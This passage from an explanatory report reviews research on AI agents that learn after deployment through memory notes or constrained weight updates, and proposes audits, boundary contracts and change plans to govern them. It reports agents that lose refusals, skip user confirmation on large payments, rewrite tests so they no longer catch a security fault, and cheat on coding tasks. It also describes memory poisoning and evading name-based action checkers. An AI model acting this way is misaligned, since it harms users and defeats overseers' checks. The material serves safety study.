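Shao and colleagues use "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They found it in the self-training models discussed earlier and also in agents with fixed weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

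Memory can also teach an agent the wrong goal. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Ten requests per test is a small sample, but the cause is unusually clear.

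In 40 other cases, the researchers wrote the agent's past experiences themselves. One medical agent, whose history favoured reassurance, suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Leading models made unsafe choices like this in 71.8% of cases on average, and in none without the memory. The researchers designed the histories to elicit such choices, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they happen in practice.

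An instruction to treat memories as references rather than rules helped only partly. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found in *MemEvoBench* that standing instructions in the prompt were not enough to protect agents from misleading memory entries and biased feedback.

Tools and working methods can go wrong in the same way. Shao and colleagues had eight models create a tool for one task and then use it in a riskier one, such as unpacking a file that might come from an attacker. The models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When software tuned another agent's sequence of steps to improve its coding, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

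The notes don't need to contain anything harmful. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then wrote a note, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with much more serious tasks. In one, the agent had to handle a $1.2 million payment run with an unverified account.

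Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. With a transcript of the original conversation instead of notes, the rates ranged from 10% to 60%.

Notes usually did more damage than transcripts because they left out the circumstances. Let $c_0$ be the situation in which the user allowed the agent to act without asking, and let $x$ be a later situation. If the note keeps the condition and the agent obeys it, the agent acts without asking only when $x = c_0$. If the note keeps only "don't ask for confirmation", the agent acts wrongly with probability

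$$P(x \neq c_0).$$

If clean-ups make up a fifth of the agent's work, that is 80% of its tasks. The researchers had a model grade 599 notes, and the model judged that 93% gave broader permission than the user had given. The transcripts kept the full circumstances and still caused harm, so agents also overgeneralise when they read.

In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests ten times. Updating the test was right each time because the code was correct. The agents then met code with a real fault and a test that correctly failed. In one case, the fault gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 33 of 60 attempts, agents with notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, while agents without notes did so in none of 15.

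Liang and colleagues built these simulated tasks to provoke such failures, and they mostly tested models from one company. The effect also varied by model. On a separate benchmark of impossible coding tasks, notes raised the cheating rate from 29% to 74% for Opus 4.8 but only from 18% to 19% for Fable 5, the strongest model tested. Stronger models weren't uniformly safer, since notes increased cheating more in Opus 4.8 than in the weaker Sonnet and Opus models.

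### Can people inspect and undo what an agent has learned?

The main argument for keeping lessons in text is that people can read them. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), knowledge in weights is hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update, which is why most deployed agents use external memory. If a model learned a user's birthday through training, nobody could point to the weights that hold it. If the birthday is in a text file, an engineer can search for it, see when the agent added it and delete the line.

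*Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, adds that a change to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says it is hard to give a lesson stored in the weights an expiry date or trace it to its source. Mao, who argues for read-only weights, adds that engineers can save successive states of an external store and compare them.

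The surveys' argument rests on how the two kinds of storage work, not on tests of how well engineers find faults. The safety experiments give it some support. Shao and colleagues could compare the same model on the same request with and without its memory, and trace a sudden change to one refund. An engineer who suspects a particular note can delete it and run the task again. Engineers have no equally simple way to remove one lesson from a set of weights.

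The ability to restore an older version is a weaker advantage of memory, because engineers can also keep old copies of the weights. Removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones is easier in text than in weights, but still harder than it looks. An agent might wrongly record that a supplier's invoices need no approval, then repeat the claim in a monthly summary and save a payment procedure that skips the approval step. Deleting the original line would leave the summary and the procedure in place.

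*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) infers that engineers have to check copies, summaries and derived rules separately, and *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes the same problem with cached outputs and skills. Spark could have this problem too, since it continually derives new rules from groups of related ones.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) proposes a way to repair the effects of a faulty memory. Software builds a graph of the claims, plans and actions that depended on the memory, keeps those with independent support, and reruns the rest. This can correct the agent's records and final answer, but some actions outside the system, such as sending a payment, can't be undone.

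Reading the notes also doesn't reliably reveal which ones are dangerous. Liang and colleagues found that how broad a permission a note gave did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely, and concluded that auditing the text alone is not enough. Developers would therefore have to test an agent with its notes loaded, much as they have to test a model after changing its weights.

### Harmless entries that combine badly

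An agent can also cause harm by combining memory entries that are each accurate. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that processed two authorised emails, one about an employee's £15,000 severance pay and the other about a colleague's £25,000. The assistant summarised them in its memory as "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure in neither email.

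To measure how such risks grow, Al-Tawaha and colleagues had to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work. They first had an assistant work through an Enron employee's emails from the period leading up to the company's collapse. Violations rose over time even for an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive. The researchers then built up the memory 200 interactions at a time and asked the same 40 questions at each stage, without saving the answers. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to what it had retrieved.

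The violation rate generally rose as the memory grew. On simulated records from a medical practice and a university, it reached 30–50% for several systems that searched their whole history, but stayed at about 10–20% for a system that relied on recent entries. Shuffling the entries didn't remove the trend, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. The researchers picked questions that had caused trouble in a pilot run, so the percentages are much higher than an ordinary office would see. Randomly chosen questions showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

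They also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer, with access to files and passwords, and gave them up to 20,000 tokens of ordinary notes about unrelated work. Violations rose with the length of the notes in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged its own unsafe behaviour.

Checking each entry as the agent saves it would probably have missed the severance problem. There are also far too many combinations of entries to check in advance. An agent that reads five of its 1,000 entries at a time could read about 8 trillion different sets. Al-Tawaha and colleagues instead built a monitor that checks what the agent has retrieved for the current request before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical data and 98% in the university data. By a rough calculation from its other scores, about half of its warnings in the medical data were false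 alarms, and more than half in the university data.

Attackers can deliberately exploit combinations of memories. Memory poisoning means planting false or harmful entries in an agent's memory, for instance through a document the agent reads. An attacker might plant one entry saying that a supplier's invoices are already approved, and another saying that the supplier has a new bank account. Either could be genuine, but together they could lead the agent to pay the attacker. According to *MemPoison* (2026), filters that check one entry at a time can miss such combinations, as well as entries that act only when a later request triggers them. Stricter filters may also reject harmless but unusual memories.

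The risk extends beyond laboratory agents. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies planted memories that take effect in later conversations, points out that widely used commercial assistants already have persistent memory. The simple defences it tested, which added instructions to the prompt, made the assistants less vulnerable only in some settings.

### New weights in an unchanged file

A growing memory changes an agent's behaviour while its weights stay the same. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to change a model's weights while the file its maker shipped stays the same. It argues that the main drawback of continual learning after release is "loss of certification" rather than computing time. After release, a file accumulates test results, safety reviews and sometimes outside approval that refer to its exact contents. Ordinary retraining produces a different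 file, so the owner has to build up that evidence again.

The method relies on rounding. Suppose a file stores each weight in four bits, as a whole number from 0 to 15, and multiplies it by a scale of 0.1. A stored 7 then means 0.70, and every original weight between 0.65 and 0.75 became a 7 when the maker rounded it. The running model can therefore use 0.73 instead of 0.70, and rounding that weight again still gives 7. The weight in use is

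$$w = \hat{w} + M\tanh(u),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the stored value, $M$ is the largest move that keeps the weight within its rounding interval, and training adjusts $u$. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight can't leave the interval however long training continues. With $M = 0.05$ and $u = 0.7$, for example, 0.70 becomes 0.73. Real files space their values less evenly, but the principle is the same.

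With changes this small, Liu and colleagues wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into published versions of the open models Qwen3 and Gemma. The update is a separate file, and subtracting it restores the original model exactly. In the largest check, which covered about 24 billion weights, every weight rounded back to its original value.

The room inside the intervals runs out. Over six rounds of teaching on a model with 8 billion weights, recall of newly taught facts fell from 76% to 38% in one run, even though the model kept almost everything it had learned before. The researchers restored some room by rounding the updated weights into a new file. They call this file a major version, and it would need its own approval. Teaching also damaged older abilities. Over one full cycle, the model's score on a common test of everyday reasoning fell by 13.7 percentage points.

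Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the updated model is a different function and that the original's validation doesn't carry over to it. Their method preserves a fixed, approved version to compare with and return to. A company could do the same by keeping a copy of the old file, or by serving an add-on such as LoRA without merging it into the weights. But the researchers also report an advantage over those alternatives: confining the changes to the intervals reduced forgetting, compared with the same add-on left unconfined, in all 16 runs that had trained successfully. The owner would still have to test the updated model, for safety as well as facts, since harmless further training has weakened refusals in other models.

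### What would count as frozen?

A test for whether a system is frozen can give different answers depending on what the tester examines.

| System | File the maker shipped | Weights in use | Behaviour after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no memory | Same | Same | Same, apart from random variation |
| Agent with a growing memory | Same | Same | Changes |
| Model with in-cell updates | Same | Different | Changes with each update |

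A customer who compared checksums of the shipped file would find no change in any of these systems. Checking the weights in use would reveal the in-cell updates but not the growing memory. A company can therefore pin a model snapshot and truthfully tell customers that the model hasn't changed, while selling them an agent whose behavior changes every week.

Regulators' definitions mostly cover more than the weights. Under the FDA's 2019 definition, a locked algorithm doesn't change with use, so an agent that learns from its notes would not be locked. The FDA's glossary refers to parameters or configuration, and it's unclear whether an agent's notes count as configuration. The FAA's category of "learning" AI would presumably include the agent, because the agent keeps changing in operation. The wording quoted earlier from the EU's exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" doesn't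 mention weights, so the exception may cover learning through notes. None of these rules would obviously exempt an in-cell update just because the original file survives.

Much of the governance of general-purpose models still depends on the weights. As Goemans and colleagues describe it, this approach assumes that a model's abilities depend mainly on the computing power and data used to train it, so developers can find dangerous abilities before release. A test of Mistral Large before release would have measured a success rate of 6.4% on the banking tasks, but Sonnet's notes raised it to 28.9% without any training. A test of Qwen3-Coder's refusals would have been out of date after three rounds of ordinary programming.

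Defining "frozen" by behaviour has the opposite problem, because it would exclude any assistant that remembers its user's name. Exempting memories of minor preferences would be risky, because the notes that led Claude to skip checks on serious tasks came from users who didn't want to confirm the deletion of an old to-do file.

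## What rules could govern agents that learn in deployment?

An agent that learns from its own work can change every day, but many duties in US state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI models, apply when a developer releases a model. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" model, and it largely decides for itself what counts as one. Researchers have proposed ways to control the learning itself. The FDA's change plans are a tested pattern to follow, though parts of them fit a customer-service agent badly.

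### What counts as a changed model

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. According to the copy in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides what counts.

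Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 that also leaves the term undefined (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The law's main duties begin in January 2028 and are substantially the same as those in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Learning after release could bring a model under the California law, because the law's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a model used $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations before release and $10^{23}$ a day afterwards, it would reach the threshold after 100 days. For a model already above the threshold, it's unclear whether 100 small updates add up to a substantial modification. It's even less clear whether an agent that learns only by writing notes is substantially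 modified, because writing notes uses no training operations. The law defines an AI model as a "machine-based system", which might include the notes, but a developer could presumably write a framework that counts only changes to the weights.

Some duties continue between releases. Large developers in California must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But a company that builds an agent on someone else's model usually has none of these duties, because it hasn't trained a frontier model.

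The developers' own documents leave room for reassessment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, states that risk assessment "may take place" after deployment, which permits a new assessment without requiring one. It treats a single capability test as a lower bound on what may emerge in use. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold, and learning in use would be an obvious condition to list. Anthropic has its own compliance framework and wants a federal law under which developers would update their published model reports after a substantial modification.

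In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute was about one model with one release date. If a model gradually acquired the same skills from its users, the two sides would first have to agree on when it had changed.

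### Yearly audits and daily changes

Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee and must be able to see unredacted documents, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

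Auditing a company's procedures suits a changing system better than testing the model once a year. Suppose a company promises to test its agent every night, and an auditor checks the records for 30 random nights a year. If the company skipped 36 nights, the auditor has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If it skipped only five, the chance is about 35%. The auditor may still learn of a bad update months after it happens, and can check only the tests that the company promised to run.

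The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same problem for government testers, who examine one version of a system while "users consume a process". Its example is a coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users who object to a refusal are security professionals, so the assistant learns that people who object usually have good reasons, and it refuses less over thousands of conversations. The original safety tests then no longer describe the assistant, even though nobody attacked it.

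Testing the assistant constantly could make matters worse, because it might learn from the tests how to pass them. Testers can mostly avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it. Using a copy wouldn't help if the assistant had already learned from ordinary users to recognise the formal wording of a test.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate how a system's behaviour develops with experience. For example, a tester could give three copies of a customer-service agent six months of simulated work and test each copy every month. One copy would serve ordinary customers, one rude customers and one dishonest customers. This would show how the agent tends to change, but only with the kinds of customer the tester thought to simulate.

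### Freezing the weights and keeping notes

The simplest rule is to freeze an agent's weights and let it learn only through notes, as Mao proposes, because engineers can inspect and delete a note more easily than a change to the weights.

Frozen weights also keep later learning from overriding safety measures. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on learning agents, argues that today's measures have a "last-mover advantage" because developers apply them last, and that an agent that learns in use removes this advantage.

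The objection is that notes can override safety training too, as the experiments with agents' memory showed. The same post warns that goals could also spread between copies of a model through a shared memory. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI that hid a bad goal throughout training would have to deceive most of its developer's tests, while a bad goal that first appeared in a few conversations after release would not face those tests. A less capable AI could therefore cause a serious failure in the second way. Redwood's example of a trait spreading during deployment is the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

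Companies could give each customer's agent a separate memory and have a person approve any note before other agents can read it. This would slow the spread of bad lessons, but also of good ones, such as those that Mistral took from a stronger model's notes.

### A boundary that only a signature can widen

*Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an agent learn freely while fixing what it has the authority to do. The proposal is for robots, but most of the design would also suit software agents. Before release, the operator writes a "boundary contract" that sets out the agent's purpose, prohibitions, powers, skills and type of memory, and who may update it. Software then computes a hash of the contract, a kind of checksum, which serves as the agent's public identity.

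The agent then works under two kinds of rule.

- If it learns something that needs no new powers, it can use the lesson at once, and software records the change in a signed log. The identity code stays the same.
- If it needs a new power, a new body or a new model supplier, the operator has to sign a "MODIFY" transaction. This changes the identity code on a public record.

A separate program checks each of the agent's actions before it happens. It looks at what the action would read, change or spend and ignores the name the agent gives it. A checker that looked only at names might block a command called "delete records" and allow one called "tidy up" that deleted the same records.

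Qin and colleagues tested four checkers on 32 attempts to get round the rules. The checker that relied on names wrongly allowed 75% of them, and two that examined the text of the commands allowed 50% and 25%. The one that traced what each command touched allowed none. These results are strong evidence against checking names, but weaker evidence that the best checker is safe, because attackers can invent methods that the test didn't include.

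Researchers also tried teaching agents the rules. Three small models taught a specific prohibition became more cautious in general, but they behaved almost the same as models given a scrambled version of the rule. Teaching the rule made no difference to two leading models because they already made sensible choices. In another test, two leading models from different companies gave identical answers to 24 questions, so an operator who relied on those questions wouldn't notice if a supplier swapped one for the other.

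Qin and colleagues acknowledge several objections.

- **The checker may be wrong.** The guarantee holds only if the program correctly works out the effect of each action, and no program can do this for every possible piece of code. They suggest allowing only a limited set of well-defined actions.
- **People may sign without reading.** An operator who gets 50 requests a day will probably approve most of them automatically. A lighter signature for routine changes would leave more attention for unusual ones.
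- **The contract may be badly written.** If it is too strict, the agent is useless, and if it is too loose, the signature protects nothing. Their reply is that people can at least read and renegotiate a written contract.
- **Nobody has tested the whole design.** They know of no agent that has gone through its full working life under such a scheme. They built the main example system themselves and ask readers to take that into account.

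A boundary also doesn't stop an agent from using its existing powers badly. If an agent is allowed to refund up to $100, it could learn to refund $95 to everyone who asks. The contract could limit total daily refunds, which would reduce the loss but not improve the agent's judgement.

### Putting the checks inside the learning process

*SoftModel* (Zhoumin Xie, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that no part of a model should ever be frozen. Xie, an independent researcher, wants "stability through governance, not immobility". The model has a working copy, which learns and can grow new parts, and a committed version, which answers users. A structural change doesn't affect the model's answers at first. For instance, a new unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so the unit has no effect until training adjusts them.

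The working copy replaces the committed version only if it passes what Xie calls a "reality gate", which requires it to score strictly higher on recent labelled examples that the model has never trained on. This is stricter than a non-inferiority margin, and it applies equally to small weight changes and complete rebuilds.

A strict comparison can still let a worse version through by chance. Suppose a candidate is truly 1 point worse than the current version, the two disagree on 4% of cases, and the gate uses 500 examples. The candidate will score higher about 11% of the time. If the system tries ten such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.89^{10}$, or about 69%. A company could use more examples, or limit the number of attempts with an error budget like the one Feng and colleagues simulated. The gate also prevents only losses that the examples measure, so a model could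 lose its refusals and still pass if no example tested them.

Xie presents the safeguards as protection against an operator who is careless but honest, so they don't cover an attacker who corrupts the labels. The evidence comes from small systems, and nobody has shown that the method works for a large language model. In a comparison with a standard method that protects old knowledge by penalising changes to important weights, SoftModel did as well or better on three of four tasks and adapted less well on the fourth. Xie prominently reports that several predictions about the benefits of growth failed.

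### Monitoring after release

Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep reassessing models after release, particularly when someone finds a new way to get better performance from them. Developers would follow public benchmarks, research papers and code-sharing sites, work with third parties that can see how customers use the model, and share information about threats. These measures mostly detect what outsiders do with a model. If an agent learned a bad refund rule, a public leaderboard would not reveal it, so the company running the agent would have to monitor its decisions.

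Goemans and colleagues suggest that the company that builds a system should share responsibility for its risks when the system is far more capable than the model inside it. They also discuss rules for agents, such as unique identifiers and limits on access, and rules for whole organisations, such as reporting channels and safety committees.

They consider the objection that these measures are premature or unworkable, because many companies build on these models, the ones that matter are hard to pick out, and rules for organisations can become box-ticking. They concede that some measures can't be introduced yet, but argue that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave everyone unprepared. This is a good reason to study monitoring now, but it doesn't show that any particular scheme would work.

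The Oxford piece goes further and suggests "continuous certification", in which regulators could watch a model's behaviour in real time. They would learn of problems sooner, but they would still need to know which changes were bad.

### Approving a range of change in advance

A regulator or customer could also agree beforehand on how far an agent may change. The Oxford piece calls these limits "drift bounds", and exceeding them would automatically trigger a new evaluation. Deciding what to measure is difficult. The in-cell method from Liu and colleagues limits how far each weight can move, yet teaching still damaged a model's older abilities, so limiting weight changes is a poor way to limit changes in behaviour.

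*Hair-Trigger Alignment* presents a proof that testing a model's visible answers before an update can't reliably determine whether it will stay safe afterward. Regulators could instead approve a testing procedure and require every new version to pass it, as in the FDA's change plans.

### A change plan for a refund agent

Suppose an online shop for household appliances uses an agent to handle 3,000 refund requests a day. The agent runs on a pinned language model and writes the rules it learns into its memory. The shop could write the following plan. The figures are invented for this example.

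| Part of the plan | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Add, reword or delete rules about what evidence to request, how the returns policy applies to a product, and which team handles a case |
| Changes that need new approval | Refunds above $100, a new tool, a dropped identity check, or a new kind of task |
| Timing | The agent collects proposed rules for a week and uses none of them until the whole batch passes |
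| Test set | The latest 800 requests that two employees have judged separately, with 100 new ones replacing the oldest 100 each week |
| Comparators | The same agent with its original rules, and with the last approved rules |
| Pass marks | At most 2 points less accurate than with the last approved rules and 4 points less than with the original ones, with improper refunds in no more than 1% of cases |
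| Triggers for a full review | Total refunds rise by 15% in a week, complaints double, or the provider retires the model |
| Rollback | Restore an earlier dated copy of the rules, then recheck the decisions made since |

If each employee spends five minutes on a request, judging 100 requests takes about 17 hours a week. As with the medical software, about 780 requests are enough for a 2-point margin if the new and last approved rules lead to different decisions in 4% of cases. The agent will differ more from its original version as it learns. If the two disagree on 12% of cases after a year, 800 requests can support a margin no smaller than about 3.4 points, so the plan allows 4 points.

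Suppose the agent proposes 14 rules one week, including one to refund anyone who threatens to leave a bad review. It learned this rule because such customers gave it high ratings afterwards, as happened in Shao's experiment. In the test, improper refunds rise from 5 to 19 of the 800 cases (2.4%), so the batch fails. Engineers find the rule, remove it and retest the other 13.

If a bad rule gets through, restoring the earlier memory takes minutes, but recovering the money is much harder, and the shop may have to accept the loss.

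### Where the medical model breaks

**Open-ended tasks.** The plan caught the bad rule because the test set contained enough customers who threatened a bad review. If only one customer in 400 did so, the test set would contain about two of them. Improper refunds would rise from 5 cases to 7 at most, and the batch would pass. Customers also react to the agent, whereas tumours don't react to software that reads scans. If somebody posted online that threatening a bad review worked, hundreds of people a day might do it, while the test set would still reflect last month's customers. The weekly limit on total refunds could catch this, but only after the shop had paid some of the improper refunds.

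**Some decisions have no settled right answer.** No test can settle whether a shop should refund a kettle that broke on day 34 of a 30-day returns period, the way a biopsy can usually settle whether a patient has cancer. If the two employees disagree on 10% of requests, 300 requests a day are disputed. The shop could count either decision on these as correct, but then the agent could drift towards refunding all of them without losing any accuracy. If it had been refunding half, at $40 each, the change would cost $6,000 a day. The shop could separately track the share of disputed requests that end in a refund, but a manager would still have to choose the right share. If the manager later shortened the returns period to 14 days, many of the old judgements would become wrong, and so would the original comparator.

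**Different copies for different customers.** Suppose the agent's maker sells it to 500 shops and each copy learns its own rules. Under the plan, the shops together would have to judge 50,000 requests a week. A small shop with 20 refund requests a week would need 40 weeks to collect 800, and its policy could change in the meantime. The FDA allows local versions only if the maker explains what differs at each site, which is hard to do in advance if the agent writes the differences itself. The maker could test shared rules centrally and allow small shops only a short list of local settings, such as the returns period. Those shops' agents would be safer but would learn much less.

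**New abilities outside the intended use.** A medical device maker chooses each change before training the new version, so it can see when a change goes beyond the device's approved purpose. But a learning agent may acquire an ability that nobody asked for. After reading hundreds of complaints about faulty heaters, the refund agent might start telling customers how to repair them. It wouldn't need a new tool, because it can send repair advice the same way it sends an apology.

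A checker like Qin's could block a refund of $101 with near certainty, because the amount is a number in a well-defined command. Dangerous advice about wiring would be harder to block, because the checker would have to interpret the message. The shop could add a classifier that stops messages about repairs, but the classifier would make mistakes, and someone would have to think of blocking that subject beforehand.
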